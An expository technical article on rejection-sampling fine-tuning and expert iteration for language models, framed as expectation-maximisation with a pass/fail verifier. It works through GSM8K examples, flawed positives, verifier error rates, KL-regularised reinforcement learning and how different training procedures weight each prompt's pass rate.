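# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration as expectation-maximisation with a pass/fail verifier

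## How a model is trained on its own checked answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on text that the model itself has written. The model produces many answers to each problem in a set, an automatic check passes or fails each one, and further training makes the passing answers more probable. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Researchers use the method under several names, mainly for mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes far less work than writing a good solution by hand. The loop closely resembles the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, and the resemblance helps explain why the training works and how it can go wrong.

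### Eight answers to one problem

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The solver has to find how many cookies each person eats, which is 6. Suppose a model writes eight outputs for this problem, each with a rationale (the written reasoning) and a final answer, and a program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 6.

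| Rationale | Final answer | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | pass |
| 2 × 12 = 24 in a batch; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | pass |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 ÷ 12 = 6 | 6 | pass |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, so 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | half a dozen | fail |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 ÷ 16 = 4.5 | 4.5 | fail |
| 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | fail |
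| 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | fail |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 86; 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375 | 5.375 | fail |

The trainer adds the three outputs that pass to the passing outputs for all the other problems in the set, fine-tunes the model on this collection, and has the new model attempt every problem again. If the training has helped, more outputs pass this time, including some on problems the old model never solved, so the next collection is better.

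One of the three passing outputs reached the correct answer by luck. It adds 4 and 2 instead of multiplying them, which makes the number of cookies a quarter too low, and then divides among 12 people instead of 16, which is also a quarter too low, so the errors cancel. Another output in the table makes only the addition mistake and gets 4.5, so the answer check discards it even though it has fewer errors than the output that passed.

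### What fine-tuning does with the passing outputs

Supervised fine-tuning is the ordinary way of teaching a language model from examples. A model with parameters θ assigns to an output y, given a prompt x, a probability p_θ(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning on the pair (x, y) adjusts θ to reduce

−Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

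so that each token of y becomes more probable after the tokens before it. In the usual case a person has written y. Here the model has, and the check stands in for the person's judgement.

The sum runs over every token, in the reasoning as well as the answer. Fine-tuning on the three cookie solutions therefore trains the model to produce "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" with the same weight as "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". In *STaR*, an early version of the loop for language models, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that rationales which lead to correct answers are better than those which do not. This holds on average in the example, where two of the three passing rationales are sound, against one of the five failing ones. But if the fine-tuned model reproduced its three training outputs in equal proportion, the share of sound solutions would rise from three in eight to two in three, and the share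 of the solution with cancelling errors would rise from one in eight to one in three. Every output would then pass, so further rounds with the same check would remove nothing.

Statisticians call this kind of filtering rejection sampling. They draw from a distribution that is easy to sample, discard the draws that fail some condition, and keep the rest. Here the condition is passing a verifier, which is any procedure v(x, y) that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It may be a comparison with a stored answer, a suite of tests for code, or a second language model that acts as judge. The pass rate, P(x), is the probability that one output sampled for x passes, estimated at about 3/8 from the eight cookie solutions. Cobbe and colleagues used "verifier" instead to mean a trained model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and they used it to pick the best of 100 attempts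 at test time. They labelled its training solutions by final answer alone, and noted that some would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after their initial pretraining, points out that when a program can recognise a right answer, nobody has to demonstrate how to reach it. The model tries its own solutions, and training favours those that end in the right answer. This saves a great deal of human labour, but it also lets solutions with cancelling errors into the training data, because their final answers are correct.

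### Valid solutions, flawed positives and wrong outputs

Outputs fall into three classes. A valid solution has the right final answer and reasoning that supports it. A flawed positive passes with the right final answer but wrong reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an output whose answer matches the stored one but that has at least one logically invalid step. Taken literally, this definition also covers outputs in which the model makes an error and then corrects it. A wrong output has a wrong final answer.

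Wrong outputs mostly fail, but a test suite may miss the case where a program breaks, and a judge model may be easy to mislead. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a stock opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, is enough to make some judge models pass bad answers. A "false positive" is any output that passes without being a valid solution, which includes both these cases and flawed positives. The table also shows the opposite error, in which a sound solution fails because it ends in "half a dozen". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching simple but brittle for this reason, and notes that current systems often add symbolic simplification to it.

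Two probabilities describe how a verifier errs:

α = Pr(v = 1 | y is not valid), the false positive rate;

β = Pr(v = 0 | y is valid), the false negative rate.

For the same outputs and the same check, α and β depend on what "correct" means. If a right answer is enough, four of the eight cookie outputs are correct, including the one with cancelling errors. The check passes none of the four incorrect outputs, so α is 0, and fails one of the four correct ones, so β is 1/4. If the reasoning must also be sound, only three outputs are correct. The check then passes one of the five incorrect outputs, so α is 1/5, and fails one of the three correct ones, so β is 1/3.

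Published work uses both meanings, sometimes within one paper. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) score their model Minerva on the final answer alone, then separately inspect a sample of its solutions by hand for right answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) also counts a right answer with incorrect reasoning as a false positive of the answer checker. The stricter meaning is the one that matters for training, because fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reasoning along with the answer. From here on, α and β are defined using the stricter meaning.

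Some care is needed with reported rates. The "false positive rate" of Lewkowycz and colleagues, which averaged 8% on a set of competition problems, is the share of right-answer outputs whose reasoning fails inspection. That differs from α, which is a share of invalid outputs. If s is the proportion of all outputs that are valid, the share of passing outputs that are false positives is

α(1 − s) / [α(1 − s) + (1 − β)s].

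With the cookie figures (s = 3/8, α = 1/5, β = 1/3) this comes to 1/3, which matches the one flawed cookie among the three that passed. A verifier with a fixed α can therefore produce a clean training set from a strong model and a dirty one from a weak model. The error rate among rejected outputs can likewise be confused with β. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* cites an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. That figure is a share of the rejected outputs, whereas β is a share of the valid ones.

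α also depends on the form of the question. A model rarely reaches a number such as 616 by accident. Zelikman and colleagues point out that on a multiple-choice test with five options, a model picks the right one about 20% of the time however bad its reasoning is. They found that settings where guessing often succeeds yield many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter them out.

### Expectation-maximisation with two coins

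The EM algorithm fits models to data that lacks information that would have made the fitting easy. Suppose there are two coins, A and B, with unknown probabilities of heads. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it three times and records the number of heads but not which coin it was. After three rounds, the record is 3, 2 and 0. If the record also named the coins, each coin's probability of heads could be estimated by dividing its heads by its tosses. Without the names, working out which coin was probably used in each round requires the probabilities of heads, but estimating those probabilities requires knowing which coin was used.

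EM starts from a guess and then alternates between its two steps. Suppose we guess that coin A lands heads with probability 2/3 and coin B with probability 1/3.

For each trial, the E-step calculates the probability that each coin was the hidden cause. Three heads in a row have probability 8/27 with coin A and 1/27 with coin B. The coins were equally likely to begin with, so the probability that A produced that trial is 8/9, and the probability that B did is 1/9. The same calculation is repeated for the other trials.

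| Heads in three tosses | Probability that it was A | Credited to A | Credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/9 | 2⅔ heads in 2⅔ tosses | ⅓ head in ⅓ toss |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1⅓ heads in 2 tosses | ⅔ head in 1 toss |
| 0 | 1/9 | 0 heads in ⅓ toss | 0 heads in 2⅔ tosses |
| Total | | 4 heads in 5 tosses | 1 head in 4 tosses |

The M-step re-estimates each coin from the tosses credited to it, as if the credits were real counts. This gives 4/5 = 0.8 for A and 1/4 = 0.25 for B. A second round from these values gives about 0.85 and 0.16. The probability of the record (3, 2, 0) rises from 0.009 under the first guess to 0.015 after one round and 0.018 after two.

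It never falls, whatever the data and the starting guess. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, proved this in general, and the argument is short. Write d for the observed data, h for the hidden part and θ_k for the parameters after k rounds. By the definition of conditional probability,

log p(d|θ) = log p(d, h|θ) − log p(h|d, θ).

We average both sides over h drawn from p(h|d, θ_k), the distribution computed in the E-step. The left side doesn't contain h, so it is unchanged. The first term on the right becomes the quantity that the M-step maximises over θ, so moving from θ_k to θ_(k+1) cannot lower it. The second term becomes the average log-probability under θ of hidden values drawn under θ_k. By Jensen's inequality, this average is never higher than it is at θ = θ_k, so the move cannot raise it. Since the second term is subtracted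 from the first, log p(d|θ_(k+1)) is at least log p(d|θ_k).

The proof requires only that the M-step not make the averaged first term worse. Dempster and colleagues call such a procedure a generalised EM algorithm. This weaker requirement is useful for neural networks, where training improves the fit without finding the best parameters.

The guarantee does not ensure that EM finds the best values. If the first guess gives both coins the same bias, EM splits the credit for every trial evenly between them, and both estimates move to 5/9 and stay there, even though better values exist. The guarantee also covers only the probability of the recorded heads, not whether coin A really produced the trials that EM credits to it.

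### From incomplete data to language models

Dempster and colleagues named the two steps and noted that others had proposed the method many times before in special circumstances. Twenty years later, *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) extended the method from missing data to reward. It mapped a learning rule that Hinton had described in 1989 onto a form of EM, and so showed conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to increase the average reward even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) applied the idea to robotics, turning learning from immediate rewards into a regression that weights each example by its reward.

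Expert iteration, by contrast, began with board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used a slow tree search to choose moves in the game of Hex, trained a fast neural network to imitate those moves, and used the network to guide the next search. Zelikman and colleagues name this work as an inspiration for STaR, which applied a similar loop to written rationales in 2022. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed in 2023. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, brought the two lines of work together in a method called ReST-EM, whose E-step samples and filters outputs and whose M-step fine-tunes on those that remain. In their formulation, a pass corresponds to the recorded heads, and the output that passed corresponds to the hidden coin.

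## The E-step: a pass as evidence, and rejection sampling as conditioning

A language model's outputs are not hidden as the coins were, since anyone can read them once the model has written them. To fit the training loop into EM, we have to imagine a record showing only that an attempt at prompt x passed, and then ask which output it probably was. Singh and colleagues represent the pass by a binary variable that equals 1 when an output earns a high reward. The model supplies a prior probability p_θ(y|x) for each output y, and the verifier likelihood p(pass|x, y) is the probability of a pass given that output. The probability of the recorded pass is a sum over everything the model could write:

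p(pass|x) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) p(pass|x, y).

For a deterministic verifier the likelihood is simply v(x, y), and the sum is the pass rate P(x).

*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the correct answer as the observed data and the rationale as the hidden part. If the verifier accepts exactly one answer string, this gives the same sum as treating the pass as observed, because the passing outputs are just those that end in that string. Treating the pass as observed also covers problems with many acceptable answers, such as programming problems, where no single program could serve as the observed answer.

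### The lower bound

The aim is to raise log p(pass|x). Nobody can compute the sum inside it, since the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. The standard way round this introduces a second distribution over outputs, q(y), which for now can be anything. We multiply and divide each term by q(y):

log p(pass|x) = log Σ_y p_θ(y|x) p(pass|x, y)

= log Σ_y q(y) · [p_θ(y|x) p(pass|x, y) / q(y)]

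≥ Σ_y q(y) · log [p_θ(y|x) p(pass|x, y) / q(y)]

= E_q[log p(pass|x, y)] − KL(q‖p_θ).

The second line is the logarithm of an average, taken under q, of the quantity in brackets. The third follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural log is 1.61, while the average of their logs is 1.10. The last line splits the logarithm in two. KL(q‖p_θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y q(y) log[q(y)/p_θ(y|x)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If q gives no probability to some outputs that can pass, the second line omits their terms, which lowers the right-hand side, so the bound still holds.

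The first term of the bound is high when q gives high probability to outputs that are likely to pass, and the second subtracts a measure of how far q is from the model. The E-step maximises the bound over q.

A deterministic verifier makes the search for the best q much simpler. The log of 0 is minus infinity, so if q gives any probability to a failing output, the whole bound is minus infinity. A usable q must therefore cover only passing outputs. Since the log of 1 is 0, the first term is then zero and the bound reduces to −KL(q‖p_θ). The best q is the distribution closest to the model in this KL divergence, among all distributions that always pass.

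That distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives for an output once we know that it passed:

q*(y) = p_θ(y|x) v(x, y) / P(x).

To check this, note that p_θ(y|x) = P(x) q*(y) for every passing output. Substituting this into the divergence gives

−KL(q‖p_θ) = log P(x) − KL(q‖q*),

which is largest when q = q*. There the bound equals log P(x), so it touches the quantity that it bounds. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, obtains the same decomposition for any non-negative reward. Xu averages the reward over all prompts before taking the logarithm, however, and this weights prompts differently from adding up log P(x) prompt by prompt, a choice that matters in the M-step.

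Dymetman (2026) calls q* the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The filtered model's divergence from the unfiltered one is −log P(x), which is about 1.4 for a prompt the model passes a quarter of the time and about 6.9 for one it passes once in a thousand attempts.

### What filtering removes and what it leaves

Suppose that for some prompt the model writes a valid solution with probability 0.20, a flawed positive with probability 0.05 and a wrong output with probability 0.75. An answer check passes the first two, so P(x) = 0.25 and log P(x) = −1.39. Here is the lower bound for four choices of q, all of which keep the model's relative probabilities within each of these three classes.

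| Choice of q | Valid | Flawed | Wrong | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, unfiltered | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −∞ |
| Valid solutions only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Half the flawed share of q* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.42 |
| The model conditioned on passing (q*) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.39 |

A flawed positive makes the recorded pass exactly as likely as a valid solution does, and the model sometimes writes flawed positives, so the posterior given a pass includes them. An E-step that removed every flawed positive would therefore have a worse bound than plain filtering.

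Conditioning divides the probability of every passing output by P(x), which here multiplies it by four. Valid solutions go from 20% of outputs to 80%, flawed positives go from 5% to 20%, and wrong outputs fall to zero. The ratio of valid solutions to flawed positives stays at four to one because conditioning preserves the relative probability of any two passing outputs y and y′: q*(y)/q*(y′) = p_θ(y|x)/p_θ(y′|x).

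The ratio would change if the verifier treated the two classes differently, and it could get worse. If the answer check also failed a quarter of the valid solutions because they ended in "half a dozen" or something similar, the passing outputs would be 0.15 valid and 0.05 flawed, a ratio of three to one.

### Keeping the passing samples

Writing down q* takes the pass rate, but drawing from it doesn't. Suppose we sample outputs from the model until one passes. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt k and is the particular output y is

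(1 − P(x))^(k−1) · p_θ(y|x) v(x, y).

Summing over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives p_θ(y|x) v(x, y)/P(x), which is q*(y), so rejection sampling carries out the E-step exactly. Each kept output takes 1/P(x) attempts on average, which is four in the example above and a thousand for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001.

Rejection sampling with a pass/fail verdict never uses the posterior's normalising constant, so the constant can remain unknown. Xu describes the reward-weighted posterior as generally intractable because this constant is unknown. Lee and colleagues call exact sampling from the posterior computationally infeasible for language models, but then describe rejection sampling as a statistically correct way of doing it. On hard prompts, rejection sampling can require a prohibitive number of samples.

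The argument also requires that the samples come from p_θ itself. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The solutions they kept therefore came from this sharpened model conditioned on passing. Sharpening can make flawed positives either rarer or more common. If a valid and a flawed solution diverge at a single token, and the valid branch is four times as likely, a temperature of 0.7 makes it about seven times as likely. If the flawed branch is the likelier one, the same setting increases its advantage instead.

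In practice, each prompt is limited to N attempts, even if none pass. Singh and colleagues drew 32 outputs for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming problems. The passing outputs are still independent draws from q*, so for a prompt that has passes, the limit makes the mixture noisy but does not bias it. In the three-class example, eight attempts yield two passes on average. About 7% of the time the prompt contributes only flawed positives, and about 10% of the time it contributes nothing. With 32 attempts, both probabilities are below 0.1%.

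Harder prompts drop out far more often, because the chance of no pass at all is (1 − P(x))^N. At a pass rate of 0.02, all 32 attempts fail more than half the time. Singh and colleagues had at least one passing solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems, so roughly a third of the set supplied no training data. The kept outputs over-represent easy prompts, both because more of the hard prompts drop out and because a prompt yields N·P(x) passes on average. Their limit of ten solutions per problem reduces this imbalance, and it does not change the mixture of solutions within each problem, provided that the choice of ten does not depend on their content.

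A prompt's samples may all fail by chance even when its pass probability P(x) is above zero. If P(x) is zero, conditioning on a pass is undefined because the formula for q* divides zero by zero, and the bound is minus infinity for every q. A standard language model gives every token sequence some probability, so P(x) is above zero whenever a passing output exists. But sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step can make P(x) zero, and a pass rate of one in a billion is zero for practical purposes.

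Lee and colleagues' version of rejection sampling stops at the first correct answer or after M attempts. If no attempt succeeds, it returns the last output, which the training step gives zero weight. They set M to 1 in their experiments, so each prompt got one attempt per round. Rationalisation shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. This supplies outputs for some of the prompts that would otherwise drop out of training, but it samples from a different distribution from q*.

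### Three readings of a verdict

The derivation assumes only that p(pass|x, y) is the probability that the verifier returns 1 for output y. For a deterministic verifier this is true by definition, however poor the verifier is. The derivation does not use the error rates α and β. If a check passed all outputs with an even number of words and no others, the lower bound would be equally valid, and rejection sampling would draw exactly from the model conditioned on writing an even number of words. On this reading, a pass is an observed event, and the E-step conditions on it.

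Practitioners usually adopt a stronger reading, treating the verdict as an estimate, always 0 or 1, of the probability that the output is correct. Under this second reading, q* is the model conditioned on its output being correct. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, classifies both answer matching and the opinions of judge models as "correctness verification", and calls the rate at which outputs earn a 1 the probability of success. Singh and colleagues likewise describe comparing final answers as a way to verify that MATH solutions are correct.

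The identification holds only if α and β are both zero, which is a reasonable approximation in some settings. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the filtered distribution as one that always answers correctly, and reports tests of its training method in Lean, a proof assistant that checks a formal proof itself as well as its conclusion. An argument that reaches the right conclusion by luck is unlikely to pass that check. With an answer check on ordinary written solutions, the second reading implies that all the training data in the three-class example are sound, when one solution in five is flawed.

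A third possibility is to use a calibrated probability, a score c(x, y) between 0 and 1 such that, for example, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are valid. The E-step would then weight each output by p_θ(y|x) c(x, y). In the example, setting this score from the verifier's error rates gives q* again. Every pass scores 0.80, the share of passing outputs that are valid, and every fail scores 0. The common factor of 0.80 cancels when the weights are normalised.

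False negatives make calibrated weighting worse. If a quarter of valid solutions fail, the calibrated score is 0.75 for a pass and 0.0625 for a fail, because 80% of all outputs fail and 5% are valid solutions that fail. Weighting outputs by these scores would make failing outputs a quarter of the training data, and 94% of those would be wrong. Calibration improves on filtering only when the score distinguishes between passing outputs, which requires information beyond the pass/fail verdict.

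Verifiers that make random errors need a different treatment. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* models the verdict as a noisy channel with a fixed false positive rate α and false negative rate β. The probability of a pass is then 1 − β for a valid output and α for an invalid one, so the lower bound stays finite even when q includes outputs that would usually fail.

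In the three-class example, α is 0.05/0.80, or one in sixteen. A noisy verifier with that α and no false negatives would also produce a training set that was 80% valid. But the other 20% would be a random selection from all the invalid outputs, and a second independent check would cut the invalid share to under 2%. An answer check passes the same flawed positives every time, so running it again removes none of them. The channel model therefore suits a judge whose verdict varies between runs much better than it suits a comparison of final answers.

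Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish choosing the distribution a model should have from approximating that distribution. Either step can go wrong independently. Exact rejection sampling leaves no approximation error in the E-step, so any flawed responses that pass the verifier and enter the training data come from the choice of target distribution, and drawing more samples won't remove them.

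### The link to KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Their paper concerns a different training method, in which the trainer adjusts the model to raise its expected reward while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as, p_0. For a single prompt the objective is

E_q[r(x, y)] − τ KL(q‖p_0),

where q is now the distribution of the model in training and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call this coefficient β, which here already stands for the false negative rate.) Dividing by τ does not move the maximum, and it gives E_q[r(x, y)/τ] − KL(q‖p_0). This is the lower bound derived above, with r/τ in place of the log-likelihood and the starting model in place of the current one. Korbak and colleagues concluded that the method is a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates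 the proof, which works like the one for q*: the objective equals a constant minus τ times the divergence of q from

q_τ(y) = p_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so q_τ is the optimum.

With a pass/fail reward, the exponential multiplies the weight of each passing output by e^(1/τ) and leaves failing outputs as they were. The share of outputs that pass becomes P e^(1/τ) / (P e^(1/τ) + 1 − P), where P is the starting model's pass rate, a formula that both Dymetman and *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) give. For the three-class example it produces these figures:

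| τ | Valid | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row is q*. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimum tends to the filtered distribution as τ shrinks, so rejection sampling and this kind of reinforcement learning have the same target distribution in the limit, if both start from the same model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats τ as a measure of how strongly to trust the evidence. With a very weak penalty, the observation is treated as certain, and with a strong one, the update is modest. But the pass rate at a given τ also depends on the starting model. By Dymetman's calculation, an optimum that passes 90% of the time needs a τ of about 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45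 if it passes half the time.

Apart from rounding, valid solutions outnumber flawed ones by four to one in every row. The exponential depends on the output only through its verdict, so all passing outputs get the same weight, whatever the value of τ. The same is true of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO rescales each reward by the mean and spread of the rewards for the same prompt. Mroueh shows that, without the clipping GRPO normally applies to its updates, the ideal result of each step is again the starting model with its probabilities multiplied by one factor for passing outputs and another for failing ones. These factors vary with the pass rate, but the ratio of valid to flawed solutions stays the same.

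Both methods also give the same result on prompts without a pass. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the starting model never passes on a prompt, the optimum is the starting model itself, because any distribution that gave a pass nonzero probability would incur an infinite penalty. The optimum is also the starting model if it always passes, because its pass rate cannot increase.

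Setting τ to exactly zero is different from letting it shrink. With no penalty, every distribution that always passes has the same expected reward of 1, including the filtered model and a model that always gives the same flawed solution that passes. As Dymetman points out, only a remaining penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model.

The results so far describe the best distribution among all possible ones, but training can only choose among those the network can represent. An ordinary language model gives some probability to failing outputs, so KL(p_θ‖q*) is infinite and the filtered model q* cannot serve directly as the target of this kind of reinforcement learning. Dymetman argues that shrinking τ then pushes a limited model towards a handful of passing outputs, because repeating one output is easier than reproducing the full spread.

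He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that pass if the first symbol equals the last, and a model that picks each symbol based only on the one before it. Nine sequences pass. At τ = 0.1 the trained model put 97% of its probability on one of them. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and large language models are far more flexible than this one, so the example shows a mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. He also fitted the same model with the divergence reversed, KL(q*‖p_θ), which is the direction that supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples minimises. That model kept far more of the variety but passed only about 39% of the time, against 35% for the starting model.

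## The M-step: which objective fine-tuning on accepted outputs climbs

The M-step keeps the E-step's q fixed and adjusts θ to raise the lower bound,

E_q[log p(pass|x, y)] − KL(q‖p_θ).

The first term does not contain θ, so the only way to raise the bound is to reduce the divergence, which is

KL(q‖p_θ) = Σ_y q(y) log q(y) − Σ_y q(y) log p_θ(y|x).

Only the last sum contains θ. It is the average log-probability that the model assigns to outputs drawn from q. The fine-tuning loss is the negative of this average, estimated from the kept samples. Supervised fine-tuning on passing outputs is therefore the M-step, as Singh and colleagues point out.

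If every prompt had its own model of unlimited flexibility, the M-step would set p_θ equal to q* in one round, and the model would always pass. A real network shares one set of parameters across all prompts, so an update that improves the pass rate on one prompt can leave another unchanged or make it worse. The result then depends on how much weight each prompt gets, which depends on how the trainer counts passes.

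### Counting passes or counting prompts

Since the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the pass rate is

∇P(x) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) v(x, y) ∇log p_θ(y|x) = P(x) · E_q*[∇log p_θ(y|x)].

Dividing by P(x) gives

∇log P(x) = E_q*[∇log p_θ(y|x)].

The right-hand side is the direction in which fine-tuning on samples from q* first moves the model.

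Suppose the trainer draws N outputs for every prompt and trains on every output that passes. A prompt yields N·P(x) passes on average, so its expected contribution to the update is N·P(x)·∇log P(x), which equals N∇P(x). Summing over prompts gives gradient ascent on the mean of P(x).

If the trainer samples each prompt until one output passes and keeps only that output, every prompt contributes one draw from q*, and the update climbs the mean of log P(x). Per-prompt normalisation, which gives each prompt's passes a total weight of 1, has the same effect as long as every prompt has a pass.

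The two objectives weight the same improvement differently. Suppose a harder prompt has a pass rate of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the prompt in the E-step example. Raising either rate by 0.05 adds the same amount to the mean of P, but it raises log P by 0.69 for the harder prompt and 0.18 for the easier one.

Both procedures are EM, but applied to different imagined data. We get the log objective if we imagine that every prompt passed, because the probability of that is the product of the pass rates. For the mean, we imagine that one attempt at a randomly chosen prompt passed and that the prompt was not recorded. The prompt is then hidden along with the output, and the posterior gives more weight to prompts that pass often. Xu's version is of this second kind, since it averages over prompts before taking the logarithm. Both datasets are invented for the derivation, so EM gives no reason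 to choose one over the other.

Singh and colleagues derive their two steps from log p(pass|x) for a single prompt, but their objective for the whole dataset averages r(x, y) log p_θ(y|x) over all samples, where r is the reward, without dividing by the prompt's pass rate P(x). Taken literally, this objective climbs the mean pass rate rather than the mean log pass rate. Their limit of ten solutions per problem partly equalises the prompts' weights. With 32 attempts, prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9 both supply ten solutions almost every time, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies about 1.6.

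### A limited number of attempts

If the trainer stops after M attempts and keeps one passing output whenever there is one, the prompt contributes with probability 1 − (1 − P)^M, and its expected update is

[1 − (1 − P(x))^M] · ∇log P(x).

With M = 1, the weight is P(x), so the expected update is ∇P(x), the gradient of the mean objective. As M grows, the weight approaches 1 and the expected update approaches the gradient of the log objective. Averaging over all passing outputs among the M attempts, instead of keeping one, gives the same expected update because each passing output is a draw from q*.

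*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the weight of samples that a different model wrote, using that model's pass rate.

Lee and colleagues derived their method from the log-likelihood of the correct answer, but the formula shows that their experiments, which used rejection sampling with one attempt per prompt, optimised the mean of P.

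### Other scalings of the pass rate

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms climb the average of h(P(x)) for some increasing function h. For M attempts with averaging over the passes, they find

h_M(P) = log P + H_M + Σ_(k>M) (1 − P)^k / k,

where H_M is the constant 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The last sum vanishes as M grows, slowly for hard prompts and quickly for easy ones.

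They apply the same analysis to GRPO, which divides each prompt's centred rewards by their standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward this is √(P(1 − P)). Dividing ∇P by it gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √P, so this is the function that GRPO climbs, up to the error from estimating the mean and standard deviation with a finite group. The derivative of h is the multiplier that each method puts on ∇P:

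| Procedure | h(P) | Multiplier on ∇P | At P = 0.25 | At P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pass | P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 arcsin √P | 1/√(P(1 − P)) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 16 attempts, average the passes | h_16(P) | [1 − (1 − P)^16]/P | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Sample until a pass | log P | 1/P | 4 | 20 |

GRPO's multiplier is lowest at a pass rate of one half and rises symmetrically on either side, so it is 4.6 at both 5% and 95%.

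Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to P itself. With a single question, all the functions rank models identically, and a model flexible enough to pass every time is optimal under all of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classifier losses, where the better one depends on the task. They also object that the logarithm can't naturally be read as maximum likelihood unless each question has a single correct answer. Treating the pass itself as the observation does allow that reading, but only through the imagined record in which every prompt passed.

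### The case for the logarithm

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view. They regard log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer, as the principled objective and expected reward as a workaround. An ordinary classifier learns by maximising the log-probability of the right label. The only obstacle to maximising log P(x) directly in a model that reasons before it answers is that the reasoning has to be sampled.

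Their argument rests on a series expansion:

log P = −Σ_(k≥1) (1 − P)^k / k.

The term (1 − P)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. One minus this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, so

∇log P = Σ_(k≥1) (1/k) ∇pass@k.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on expected reward keeps only the k = 1 term. To see what M attempts achieve, note that (1/k)∇pass@k equals (1 − P)^(k−1) ∇P. The first M of these add up to [1 − (1 − P)^M]/P times ∇P, which is the expected update from the budget formula. Averaging over the passes among M attempts therefore optimises the first M terms of the series exactly. In most reinforcement learning, drawing more samples reduces the noise in the gradient of a fixed objective. Here it also changes the objective. (The version that Tajwar and colleagues run, which they call MaxRL, subtracts a baseline to reduce noise and skips prompts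 without a pass, which shortens the series by one term.)

The experiments tested the weighting in reinforcement learning, with fresh samples for every update, rather than in long rounds of fine-tuning. One trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to find paths through mazes, and another trained a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. Both used 128 attempts per prompt. RLOO, one of the baselines, optimises expected reward, and PKPO optimises pass@k for one chosen k, here 16.

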